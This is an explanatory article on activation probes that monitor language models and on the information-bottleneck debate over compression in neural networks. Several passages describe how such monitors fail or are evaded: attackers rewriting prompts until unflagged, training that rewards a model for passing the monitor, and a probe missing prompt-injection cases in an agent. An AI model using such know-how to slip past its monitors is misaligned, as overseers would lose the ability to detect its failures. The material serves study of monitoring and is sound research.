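# The information bottleneck debate and compressed monitors of model internals

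## Monitors that read a model's activations, and the information bottleneck

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a running neural network and raises an alarm when they match a pattern associated with a problem, such as a language model inventing a citation. Most monitors read a vector of several thousand numbers. Some first compress the vector into a shorter or noisier summary, and the usual argument for doing so comes from the information bottleneck, a method from information theory that dates from 1999. Researchers have argued since 2017 about what the theory behind it explains. For people who rely on these monitors, the practical question is whether compression provides any guarantee or helps only as ordinary regularization does, by keeping the classifier from fitting accidents of its training data.

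### What a monitor reads

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own main vector of numbers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of such models, describes this vector as a shared memory to which each layer adds its results. The activations, A, are whichever of the model's internal numbers a monitor takes as input. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations to predict a label, Y, while the model itself stays unchanged. The probe becomes a monitor when an operator sets a threshold and lets scores above it trigger a response, such as a warning, a refusal or a human review.

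Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a monitor for made-up names, dates and citations. For each token it takes the vector h from a layer 95% of the way up the model and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w holds one learned weight for each number in h, and b is a learned constant. The result lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the token belongs to an invented entity. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. For labels, the researchers had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, pick out the entities in thousands of long answers and check each one by web search.

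The probe reached an AUC of 0.87 on answers from Llama-3.3-70B. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen invented entity scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, and guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy, a more compute-intensive method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. With the threshold set so that the probe wrongly flagged 10% of real entities, it correctly flagged 65% of invented ones.

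Monitors of this type already run in products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings shaped the misuse monitors in Google's public Gemini models. Probes are attractive because they are cheap. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe is the only extra expense, and their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a second language model as a judge.

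### Why compress the activations

That saving comes from reading activations, whether or not they are compressed. A probe that reads all of them already takes little compute to run, so compression would mostly save on storing and moving vectors. A prompt to Gemini can contain up to a million tokens, each with its own vector. Kramár and colleagues found that training on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations overflowed the accelerators' memory. A shorter code for each token would reduce the memory needed, but they instead designed probes that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

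Scarce labels are a better reason to compress a monitor's input. A linear probe on thousands of numbers has thousands of weights to fit, and a developer may have only a few confirmed cases of the behaviour. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, worked out when a smaller input helps. In their model, a learner finds the principal components of unlabelled data, the directions along which the data vary most, and then fits a linear regression on the leading ones. Keeping the fewest components gives the lowest error on new cases when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are few. With little unlabelled data, the leading directions are unreliable, and it is better to keep more of them. The proofs assume Gaussian data with a single dominant direction, and the best number of components also depends on how well the task lines up with that direction.

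When positive examples are scarce, adding negative ones, which are easy to get, can also improve a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and for dishonesty on one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds of negative examples raised the AUC of their best probes by about 0.05 over training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

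Compression can also curb overfitting, and one experiment comes close to addressing the question about regularization. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, froze image-recognition networks and trained probes on 5,000 pictures after deliberately corrupting up to 40% of the labels. At 40% noise, a default probe on one network's 1,280 features classified 49% of test images correctly. Reducing the features to about 60 principal components raised that to 85%. They then used some clean examples to tune the full-size probe's ordinary penalty on large weights. The tuned full-size probe beat the compressed probe, which was also tuned, in all six noisy settings, though for that network at 40% noise the margin was only 85.9% to 85.3%. Wrong labels are a realistic worry for monitors too. When Obeso and colleagues had a person recheck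 50 of their automatic labels, the person agreed with 84% of them.

The last reason is readability, since a code of ten numbers gives a person less to inspect than a vector of eight thousand. But a short code does not guarantee that each number has a single meaning. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Zhang and colleagues explain, because networks represent more features than they have neurons. The standard tool for separating these concepts, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites activations as a longer vector rather than a shorter one, with most entries zero.

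### Information in bits

A small example is enough to define the quantities in the bottleneck. Suppose the activations have only two states, high and low, and that half of all entities are invented. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| | Invented | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| A low | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) measures uncertainty about the label Y. Before A is known, both labels are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. If A is high, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy falls to 0.722 bits. By symmetry, it falls to the same value if A is low. Mutual information is the average drop in entropy, so I(A;Y) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. Guessing the label from A is right 80% of the time, even though A removes only about 28% of the uncertainty.

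Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q. With the 0.8/0.2 odds after the reading as p and the 0.5/0.5 odds before it as q, the divergence is 0.8·log₂(1.6) + 0.2·log₂(0.4) = 0.278 bits. This matches the previous figure because mutual information is the average divergence of the odds after seeing A from the odds before.

Now let a code Z copy A, but flip it at random one time in ten. Z still carries 0.531 bits about A. It points to the right label 74% of the time and carries 0.173 bits about Y, down from 0.278. By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on the label only through A, then I(Z;Y) ≤ I(A;Y), so compression never adds information about the label, and no later step can recover the lost bits. When a compressed monitor does better, it is because compression makes it easier to learn from a limited set of training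 examples.

The inequality also applies to activations. Because the model computes them from its input, they contain no information about the label that the complete input lacks, as Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. A probe is useful because it makes information about the label easy to extract.

### The bottleneck method

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) starts with the example of speech. A recording takes far more bits than a transcript of the same words, so if only the words matter, a compressor can discard most of the recording. Conventional lossy compression needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how bad each error is, but nobody knows the right rule for speech. The paper instead defines relevant information as information about a second variable, here the transcript.

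Statisticians have an older name for the ideal result. A sufficient statistic of A for Y is a function of A that keeps everything A reveals about Y. It is minimal if one can compute it from any other sufficient statistic, which means it carries nothing superfluous. For a yes-or-no label, the minimal sufficient statistic amounts to a single number, the probability of "yes" given the activations, and the output of a linear probe is an attempt at exactly that number. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, explain how the bottleneck loosens this ideal: the code may be partly random, and it may give up some information about the label in return for more compression. The best code is the one that minimizes

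−I(Z;Y) + β·I(A;Z).

The weight β is the penalty for each bit that the code retains about the activations. (The 1999 paper attaches β to the label term instead, so its β is the reciprocal of this one.) The example from the table shows the effect of this penalty.

| Code | I(A;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.3 | Loss at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of A | 1 | 0.278 | −0.178 | 0.022 | 0.222 |
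| Copy with one flip in ten | 0.531 | 0.173 | −0.120 | −0.014 | 0.092 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact copy has the lowest loss when the trade-off is set to 0.1, the noisy copy at 0.3, and a constant, which gives a monitor no information, at 0.5. Tishby and colleagues state explicitly that the trade-off has no single right setting.

They also derived the form of the best code, in which the probability of assigning activations a to a code value z is proportional to p(z)·2^(−D/β). Here D is the divergence, in bits, between the label odds given a and the label odds given z. Two activation vectors that imply the same label odds therefore have the same probability of being assigned to each code value, however else they differ. D follows from the minimization as the measure of error and did not have to be chosen beforehand.

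The information plane is a chart of this trade-off, with I(A;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical axis. Each code in the table is one point on the chart. The best achievable points form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, and β is the slope of the curve at the chosen point. Researchers later drew the same chart for a network's hidden layers, plotting each layer's information about the input and about the label as training progressed.

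Finding the best code requires the joint distribution of A and Y. For vectors with thousands of entries and only a few thousand samples, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy consider this infeasible even numerically. Practical detectors instead minimize a variational bound, which can be computed, and most of them make the code noisy to do so.

### Two claims under one name

People use "the information bottleneck" for two claims about neural networks, either of which could be true without the other. The first, disputed since 2017, is that ordinary networks compress on their own during training, as a hidden layer first gains information about the label and then loses information about the input. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that this would be remarkable, because the training procedure does not explicitly encourage compression. The second is that a classifier does better on new data if its developer adds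 a compression penalty to the loss.

The 2017 claim is about the monitored model, so it bears on what is left in the activations when a probe reads them. Even if it were true of language models, they would compress towards their own training target, usually the next token, and whether traces of an invented name survived would depend on how much they helped predict that target. The claim about the penalty is about the monitor, whose designer chooses both the label and β. Refuting or confirming the 2017 claim therefore doesn't show whether bottleneck monitors work.

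### What a guarantee could cover

The term "guarantee" is just as vague. A guarantee might cover new cases from the same source as the training data, cases from a changed source, kinds of failure absent from the labels, or a system optimized against the monitor.

Mathematics is most useful when new cases come from the same source as the earlier ones. Theorems about the generalization gap, the difference between error on the training examples and expected error on new ones, apply to this situation, as does a simple bound on false alarms that Gao uses. If the monitor's scoring rule is fixed before m independent harmless cases are collected, and the threshold is set at the highest score among them, the probability that more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed the threshold is at most 0.95^m. This drops below 5% once m reaches 59. The bound holds for any scoring rule, so it does not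 require a bottleneck.

The bound doesn't cover how many real failures the monitor catches. In one of Gao's tests, on an agent exposed to malicious instructions hidden in its tools' output, a probe with an AUC of 0.92 caught none of 38 bad cases at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms. A 5% false-alarm rate per reading also becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent readings, and a monitor that scores every token takes far more than ten.

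None of this holds when the source changes. Kramár and colleagues report that a probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones, because averaging dilutes the score of a short harmful passage. The monitored model can also change. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examined frozen probes under 12 kinds of routine update and found that some went stale. In a targeted set of tests, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired every stale probe without new labels.

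Compression could help with a changed source if the code happened to keep what both sources share. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a deception probe using 8 to 15 well-chosen principal components did nearly as well on a new source as a probe trained on that source. But the search for those components used labels from the new source, which an operator facing an unforeseen change would not have.

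Failures that the labels don't cover are even harder to detect. Obeso and colleagues' labels mark invented entities, so they don't cover a false claim that a real scientist won a real prize. Their probe did detect wrong answers to mathematics problems, with an AUC of 0.86, so a probe can detect some failures beyond its labels, but nothing in the training ensured this. A bottleneck adds another risk because its penalty favours discarding information that doesn't help predict Y. If a new kind of failure is discovered later, an operator who kept only the codes may no longer have the information needed to detect it, whereas one who kept the activations can train a second probe on them.

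Finally, an attacker can rewrite a prompt until the monitor no longer flags it, and training that rewards a model for passing the monitor can unintentionally have the same effect. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. A small I(A;Z) gives little assurance against such evasion, because mutual information is an average over the cases that a source normally produces, and optimization against a monitor selects for rare cases that barely affect the average.

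## The tanh network that seemed to compress, and its ReLU replications

The claim that ordinary networks compress on their own during training comes from a toy experiment. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reports training small networks and tracking how many bits each hidden layer, T, carried about the input and the label. The compression disappeared when other researchers changed the activation function, and much of the argument since has been about how to measure information at all. Anyone who wants to state how many bits a monitor's code keeps faces the same measurement problem.

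### The 2017 experiment

Each input was a row of 12 binary digits representing 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. The 4,096 possible patterns were equally likely, so the input carried exactly 12 bits. Rotating a pattern on the sphere didn't change its label. Rotations sort the patterns into 64 groups, and knowing a pattern's group is as useful for predicting the label as knowing the exact pattern. Identifying the group takes at most 6 bits, so a network could discard at least 6 of the 12 without losing information about the label.

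The largest networks had fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each neuron took a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passed it through tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens towards −1 and 1. The final layer used a similar function that ranges from 0 to 1. The researchers trained the networks without explicit regularization, using stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples.

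To measure information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's output fell into. A layer's state was the combination of its neurons' bins. Each input pattern produces exactly one combination, so the estimate of I(X;T) is the entropy of the combinations, H(T), which falls when the patterns are concentrated in fewer combinations. Three neurons already have 27,000 possible combinations, so every layer except the two-neuron one had enough to keep all 12 bits.

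They did this for 50 networks with different random starting weights and different random training samples. With 85% of the patterns in the training set, the layers' information about the label rose during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data). Their information about the input then fell slowly until training ended, thousands of epochs later. All 50 networks followed similar paths across the information plane and ended close to the curve of best achievable codes.

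Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby drew three conclusions that later became the centre of the dispute. They took the two phases, fitting and then compression, to be a general property of deep networks trained this way. They believed compression was largely why deep networks avoid overfitting, and they attributed compression to the randomness of the batches.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to randomness in the gradients, the directions in which each batch pushes the weights. Early in training, the gradients from different batches mostly point the same way, and the weights drift steadily towards lower error. After about 350 epochs in this experiment, the average gradient had become small compared with the variation between batches, and from then on the weights mostly wandered at random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this wandering spreads the weights out as far as a low training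 error permits, and thereby maximizes H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the layer's state is known. Since I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) and H(X) is fixed at 12 bits, any rise in H(X|T) lowers I(X;T), the layer's information about the input, by the same amount.

Two of their observations fit this picture less well. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase removed much of the layers' information about the label, and they attributed the resulting overfitting largely to compression. They also noted that the weights grew considerably during training, which turned out to be important.

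### The same network with ReLU

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues first ran the original code and obtained the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, x) and is much more common in practice. Because ReLU has no upper limit, they placed 100 equal bins between the lowest and highest values that any neuron reached during training. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, with no compression phase. Both networks did well on new examples.

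A toy task with crude bins might be a special case, so they also trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. These networks had a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons followed by three of 20. Here the team used a kernel estimator, which calculates the information as if Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ had blurred each layer's output. For P inputs that produce the output vectors h₁ to h_P, it gives an upper bound:

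I(X;T) ≤ −(1/P) Σᵢ log₂[ (1/P) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ]

The bound equals log₂ P, or 13.3 bits for the 10,000 test images, if all the vectors lie far apart compared with σ, because only the j = i term then counts in each inner sum. It is zero if all the vectors coincide. With σ² = 0.1, the tanh layers compressed, but the ReLU network compressed only in its output layer, which used a saturating function. The MNIST results come from a single training run because the calculation needed a lot of computation.

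On the original task, the kernel estimator and a second estimator based on distances between neighbouring points showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU. The team also tried softsign, which flattens on both sides but more gradually than tanh, and softplus, a smoothed ReLU. The softsign network compressed modestly, and the softplus network did not compress.

### How one neuron seems to lose information

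Saxe and colleagues explained the difference with a model of a single neuron. Its input X follows a standard normal distribution, and its output is h = tanh(wX), where w is the weight. Because h is a continuous function of a continuous input, the true mutual information between them is infinite. It becomes finite only when researchers add bins or noise for the analysis.

Four equal bins are enough to work through the effect by hand. Their inner edges lie at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Since tanh reaches 0.5 when its argument is 0.549, the output falls between 0 and 0.5 whenever X lies between 0 and 0.549/w. For w = 10, that happens with probability 0.022, and the outermost positive bin receives 0.478. The negative side mirrors the positive one, so the estimated information is

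−2·(0.022·log₂ 0.022 + 0.478·log₂ 0.478) = 1.26 bits.

The table repeats the calculation for other weights and adds two variations.

| Weight w | Share of inputs in the two outermost of four bins | tanh, four equal bins | tanh, edges evenly spaced in wX | ReLU, bins 0.5 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.00 bits |
| 1 | 58% | 1.98 bits | 3.06 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 10 | 96% | 1.26 bits | 6.37 bits | 3.56 bits |
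| 100 | 99.6% | 1.04 bits | 9.69 bits | 5.33 bits |

When the weight w is tiny, all outputs are close to zero, and the bins show only the sign of X, which is 1 bit. As w grows, the outputs spread over all four bins, and the estimate peaks at 2 bits when w is about 0.81. As w grows further, the outputs concentrate in the two end bins, and the estimate falls back towards 1 bit. But the neuron loses no information at any of these weights, because anyone who knows h and w can recover X exactly as artanh(h)/w.

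As a tanh network trains, it moves down the rows of this table. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so a network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function. To learn a harder rule, it has to increase its weights until some neurons saturate. As the weights grow, the estimated information rises and then falls, which looks like fitting followed by compression. Saturation would also help explain why training slows in the second phase, since gradients shrink where tanh is flat.

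A ReLU neuron behaves differently because it flattens on only one side. The negative half of the inputs all produce zero, while the positive half spreads over more bins as the weight grows. At large weights, each tenfold increase in the weight adds roughly half of log₂ 10, or 1.7 bits, to the estimated information. The estimates are therefore misleading for both neurons. The ReLU neuron's estimate keeps rising even though the neuron erases the differences between negative inputs, while the tanh neuron's estimate falls even though it erases nothing.

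The choice of bins alone can also reverse the result for tanh. In the fourth column, the bin edges are 0.5 apart in wX, the neuron's weighted input, and tanh converts them into edges for the output. This packs the bins tightly near −1 and 1, where the outputs crowd together, and the estimate rises with the weight. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins this way for the full tanh network, compression disappeared from most layers. They also tried bins as fine as the computer's number format. The estimate for most layers then stayed at 12 bits throughout training. It fell only in the smallest layers near the output, at the very end of training, when outputs came so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded different outputs to the same value.

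Noise added for the analysis causes a similar problem. For a linear neuron with output wX and added noise of standard deviation σ, the information is ½·log₂(1 + w²/σ²), which is 0.5 bits when w = σ = 1. Dividing this weight by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weight by 10 leaves the network's function and errors unchanged, but the estimate drops to 0.007 bits. If the noise existed only in the analysis, a developer could make a monitor's code look highly compressed in the same way, by shrinking its numbers. When the monitor adds the noise before making its decision, as most bottleneck detectors do, the noise limits the information the decision can use, so the number of bits has a definite meaning.

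### Generalization with and without compression

A single-neuron model leaves out other ways a real layer could compress. Several neurons could come to carry the same signal, or the layer could learn to ignore irrelevant parts of the input. To look for such effects, Saxe and colleagues studied linear networks, whose neurons pass on their weighted sums unchanged. With Gaussian inputs and a fixed amount of added noise, they could calculate the information exactly, without bins or estimators. Another linear network, the teacher, generated the answers, so they could also calculate the expected error on new examples exactly.

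None of these networks compressed. One still generalized well, while another, trained on as many examples as it had inputs (100 of each), overfitted badly. The information about the input changed in much the same way in both, so it couldn't be used to predict which network would do better on new examples.

They also found that when they trained the original tanh network on 30% of the patterns, it overfitted modestly even though its layers compressed substantially. This agrees with what Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had seen with 5% of the patterns. Together, these results show that compression, as measured here, is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new examples, but they don't rule out that it helps in some settings.

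In the linear experiments, every direction in the input varied equally and was equally likely to matter for the answer, so the network had little to discard and compression was unlikely. Saxe and colleagues therefore ran another version with 100 inputs, only 30 of which affected the answer. The hidden layer's total information about the input still showed no compression phase. But its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the 30 relevant ones increased. The network discarded irrelevant information while it was learning the task, rather than in a separate phase.

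This experiment bears most directly on probes. A layer can lose information about one aspect of its input while its total information rises, so the total does not show whether the layer still holds the facts a monitor needs. If the same is true of a language model's layers, a probe trained to detect the particular behaviour is a better test than an estimate of total information.

### Training without random batches

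The claim about randomness is easier to test, because training does not have to be random. In full-batch gradient descent, every update uses the entire training set, so differences between batches cannot make the weights drift randomly. Saxe and colleagues trained tanh and ReLU networks with and without this randomness. With both methods, the tanh networks compressed strongly and the ReLU networks did not compress.

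They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random wandering affects which weights a training run ends up with, so it explains differences between runs, whereas H(X|T) measures how uncertain the input remains given a layer's state within a single trained network. Even if the wandering spreads the weights as widely as possible across runs, there is no general reason for the layers of any one network to become less informative.

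The gradient change that was supposed to trigger compression also happens without it. Saxe and colleagues saw the average gradient become small relative to its variation in every network they checked, including linear networks and ReLU networks that never compressed.

### The original authors' reply

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) recount in *Information Bottleneck* that the original authors responded to the rebuttal before it was accepted, in a comment on the conference's open review site titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that showed two phases. Saxe and colleagues then added the kernel and nearest-neighbour estimators to their paper and still did not find the two phases in their own ReLU networks. Noshad and colleagues later tested the disputed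 example with a new estimator and found both phases.

The original position changed little. *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, a conference abstract from March 2018, again credited noisy gradients with bringing layers to the bottleneck optimum. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), the first author of the 2017 paper, replied more fully in a doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. Shwartz-Ziv objects that Saxe and colleagues used one range of bins for all layers and all stages of training, and one fixed level of noise in their kernel estimator, even though the size of ReLU outputs varies enormously.

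Shwartz-Ziv also lists studies that found compression in ReLU networks. In one, Darlow and Storkey trained a second network to reconstruct images from the hidden layers of a large image classifier. The estimated information rose briefly and then declined for much longer. But this method gives only a lower bound, which can fall when the images become harder to reconstruct, even if the layer still contains the information.

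The thesis adds an experiment on randomness, in which Shwartz-Ziv trained networks with different batch sizes and recorded when compression began and when noise came to dominate the gradients. The two moments shifted together roughly linearly. This would be expected if noise caused compression, but also if compression and noise-dominated gradients both followed from the training error levelling off. Full-batch training distinguishes between these explanations, but the thesis does not address the full-batch result when it discusses the criticism.

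### Estimators that adapt to each layer

The objection about fixed bins was sound. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) found that the largest output in a ReLU network can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and stages of training. If the same binning range is used throughout, all the outputs of a layer with small outputs can fall in the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues set new bin edges for every layer at every epoch, so that each bin contained the same number of distinct values. In a second estimator, they scaled the added noise to the largest output in the layer.

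Equal-count bins remove the simplest form of the saturation effect. For the single tanh neuron in the table, four such bins would give 2 bits at every weight, as long as the computer could still distinguish the outputs. More generally, multiplying all of a layer's outputs by the same number does not change the estimate.

Chelombiev and colleagues applied these methods to the original 12-digit task with 50 random starting points for each activation function. Some ReLU networks compressed, some only gained information, and others had hidden layers that barely changed. In some cases compression came before fitting, the reverse of the 2017 order. Averaged over all 50 ReLU networks, the effects mostly cancelled out. Tanh still compressed the most, but three functions that don't saturate on both sides (ELU, Swish and a shifted softplus) also compressed on average.

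These results undercut the strongest claims on both sides of the debate. A compression phase is not a general property of deep networks, since many ReLU networks learned without one. But a network can also compress without an activation function that saturates at both ends. In the abstract of their 2018 conference paper, Saxe and colleagues wrote without qualification that ReLU networks do not compress. In the 2019 paper, they limited the abstract's claim about activation functions to information computed with simple binning, and wrote in the discussion only that ReLU networks do not always compress.

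Chelombiev and colleagues also trained their ReLU networks with L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights. The networks then compressed strongly, even on average, and their test accuracy kept improving instead of declining late in training. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis reports a similar finding by Elad and colleagues, whose ReLU networks compressed on MNIST only when trained with a weight penalty. Compression might be how the penalty prevents overfitting, or it might be a side effect. So if a monitor with a bottleneck shows both lower information and better test accuracy, that is not evidence that the bottleneck does more than ordinary regularization.

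Chelombiev and colleagues found that networks whose hidden layers compressed more were not significantly more accurate. Compression in the output layer did correlate with accuracy. This is unsurprising on a yes-or-no task, because a network that confidently gives the right answers has outputs close to one of two extremes, which carry about 1 bit. The team acknowledges that their networks were tiny, that they had not derived their estimators rigorously, and that their compression score was improvised.

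### Exact counts in rounded networks

Better estimators could not settle the matter, because each still added its own bins or noise to a network that had neither. Lorenzen and colleagues avoided this by building the rounding into the network. They limited each neuron's output to 256 possible values during training, so the next layer received only the rounded number. Two inputs that produced the same rounded values in a layer were indistinguishable from that point on, and the researchers could calculate the information exactly.

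*Information Bottleneck* (2021) first reproduces both sides of the dispute with conventional binning. An appendix to the preprint reports two clear phases in the tanh network with 30 bins and no compression in the ReLU network with 100 bins, but both results depend strongly on the number of bins. With exact counts, averaged over 50 runs on the same task, only the last hidden layer of the tanh network compressed, and most of the earlier layers kept almost all of their information. None of the ReLU network's hidden layers compressed. The output layer compressed in both networks.

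Saturation actually discards information in such a network, because outputs crowded near −1 or near 1 round to the same value and the next layer cannot distinguish them. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the 2017 compression was not purely an artefact of binning. But their exact result supports compression in only one hidden layer, whereas the original charts showed it in many.

They also tested ReLU networks on handwritten digits. A network that narrowed to two neurons compressed slightly, but reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and their hidden layers held the maximum possible information throughout training. So the more accurate networks discarded less information, although the narrow network's shape also limited its accuracy.

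The wider literature is just as divided on whether networks compress. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) tabulates 20 lines of research: six found compression, five did not and nine had mixed results. The studies used different networks and estimators, so the tally is weak evidence of how common compression is. Geiger argues that many reported cases of compression reflect outputs shrinking or clustering together, and finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization more convincing than the evidence for it.

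The objection about randomness has held up best of the original objections. Small tanh networks compress even under full-batch training, so random batches are not necessary for compression, at least in those networks, and neither the thesis nor the work with adaptive estimators provides a counterexample. The objection about generalization also stands for hidden layers, where Chelombiev and colleagues found no significant link between compression and generalization, even with estimators designed to answer the criticism. The claim that ReLU prevents compression has not held up in its original form.

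Saxe and colleagues still thought that an explicit penalty on information could lead to useful training methods for networks with noise or rounding built in.

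## Networks with noise inside: compression as clustering

Noise or rounding has to be part of the network for a measured loss of information to be real. In an ordinary network like those used in 2017, each input always produces the same activations, and with a function such as tanh, the true information between input and layer is either infinite or a constant that training cannot change. The estimates that rose and fell in the 2017 charts must therefore have tracked something else, which researchers identified by training networks with real noise in every hidden layer.

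### Why the true value is infinite or constant

In a network with randomly drawn weights and a strictly increasing activation function, two different inputs x and x′ produce different outputs at every layer with probability one. A neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b for one and w·x′ + b for the other. These sums are equal only if w·(x − x′) = 0, which has probability zero, and the activation function turns different sums into different outputs. The same argument applies to each later layer. Even a layer with a single neuron can give every example in a finite dataset its own output.

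Suppose the input is one of n equally likely examples. The layer has a different state for each, so the state identifies the input and H(X|T) = 0. Therefore I(X;T) = H(X) = log₂ n. For the 4,096 patterns in the 2017 experiment, this is 12 bits, or ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The value is the same in every layer, before and after training.

If the input is continuous, no single input value has positive probability, and the same is true of a neuron's output. One can therefore divide the output's range into k equally likely intervals, for any k. The input determines which interval the output falls in, so the interval carries log₂ k bits about the input. The exact output carries at least as much, and k has no upper limit, so I(X;T) is infinite.

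Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved the continuous case more generally, requiring only part of the input's distribution to be continuous. Their theorem covers tanh and leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, but not ordinary ReLU, which can map a whole range of inputs to zero and so can leave the information finite.

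Amjad and Geiger focus mainly on training. For a deterministic network, the bottleneck loss is either infinite or flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. Mutual information also does not change under any reversible transformation of the activations. They construct two networks with the same bottleneck loss and perfect information about the label, but a single threshold separates the classes in only one of them. In another pair with equal losses, only one network misclassifies a slightly disturbed input. So even a perfect score on the original bottleneck loss does not guarantee that a simple probe can read the label or that the answer survives small disturbances. They credit the good results of bottleneck-trained classifiers at least partly to the changes that made training possible, such as added noise and substitute loss terms.

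The constant case carries over to language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard text-generating transformers, different prompts almost surely produce different activation vectors at the last token, and that gradient descent preserves this property. So if n prompts are equally likely, the last-token vector almost surely carries log₂ n bits about which one it was, whatever the model has learned. The theorem doesn't cover rounding or activation functions with kinks. In billions of tests on six models, they found no two prompts that shared a vector. Their algorithm reconstructs the exact prompt from one layer's activations at all token positions, by trying possible tokens at each position until one matches, so stored activations can be as sensitive as the prompts.

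### Putting real noise in the layers

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made the information finite by adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every hidden neuron's output. The next layer receives only the noisy values, so the rest of the network can't recover what the noise obscures. Binning and kernel estimates blur the activations only in the researcher's calculation.

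They trained four-layer classifiers with tanh activations on the MNIST digits to check that such networks resemble ordinary ones. The table gives the number of errors on 10,000 images, averaged over eight runs.

| Training | Errors (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| No noise | 50 ± 4.6 |
| σ = 0.05 | 50 ± 5.0 |
| σ = 0.1 | 51 ± 6.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | 86 ± 9.8 |
| σ = 0.5 | 2,200 ± 520 |
| Dropout instead of noise | 39 ± 3.9 |

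The researchers switched the noise off for testing, so the errors reflect what the networks learned, not the effect of noise during testing. Noise up to 0.1 made almost no difference, and at low noise levels the networks' internal vectors also resembled those of the noise-free network. Dropout, an ordinary regularizer that disables random neurons during training, reduced errors by about a fifth, while noise did not reduce them at any level. None of these networks had a penalty on information, so the comparison does not test a bottleneck.

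### The cost of an estimate

Even with noise, nobody can calculate the information exactly in a network of this kind. Goldfeld and colleagues estimate it from

I(X;T) = h(T) − average over inputs x of h(T|X = x),

where h is differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous quantities. For h(T), they run many inputs through the network and record the layer's output just before it adds its own noise. Centring a Gaussian of the known width σ on each recorded point gives an approximate distribution for T, and random sampling from it yields the entropy. For h(T|X = x), they run the same input repeatedly, with new noise in the earlier layers each time, and treat the recorded points in the same way. Generic estimators do not exploit the known shape of the noise, and they need far more samples as layers get wider.

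For a tanh layer with d neurons and n samples, they proved that the expected error is at most

[8·c^d + d·log(1 + 1/σ²)] / (4√n),

where c is a fixed constant. Halving the bound takes four times as many samples, and the term c^d grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For their noisy version of the 2017 network, whose widest hidden layer has 10 neurons, the theorem requires 4 billion samples to keep the error to about 0.8 nats. They used 4 million, having found that more did not change the results.

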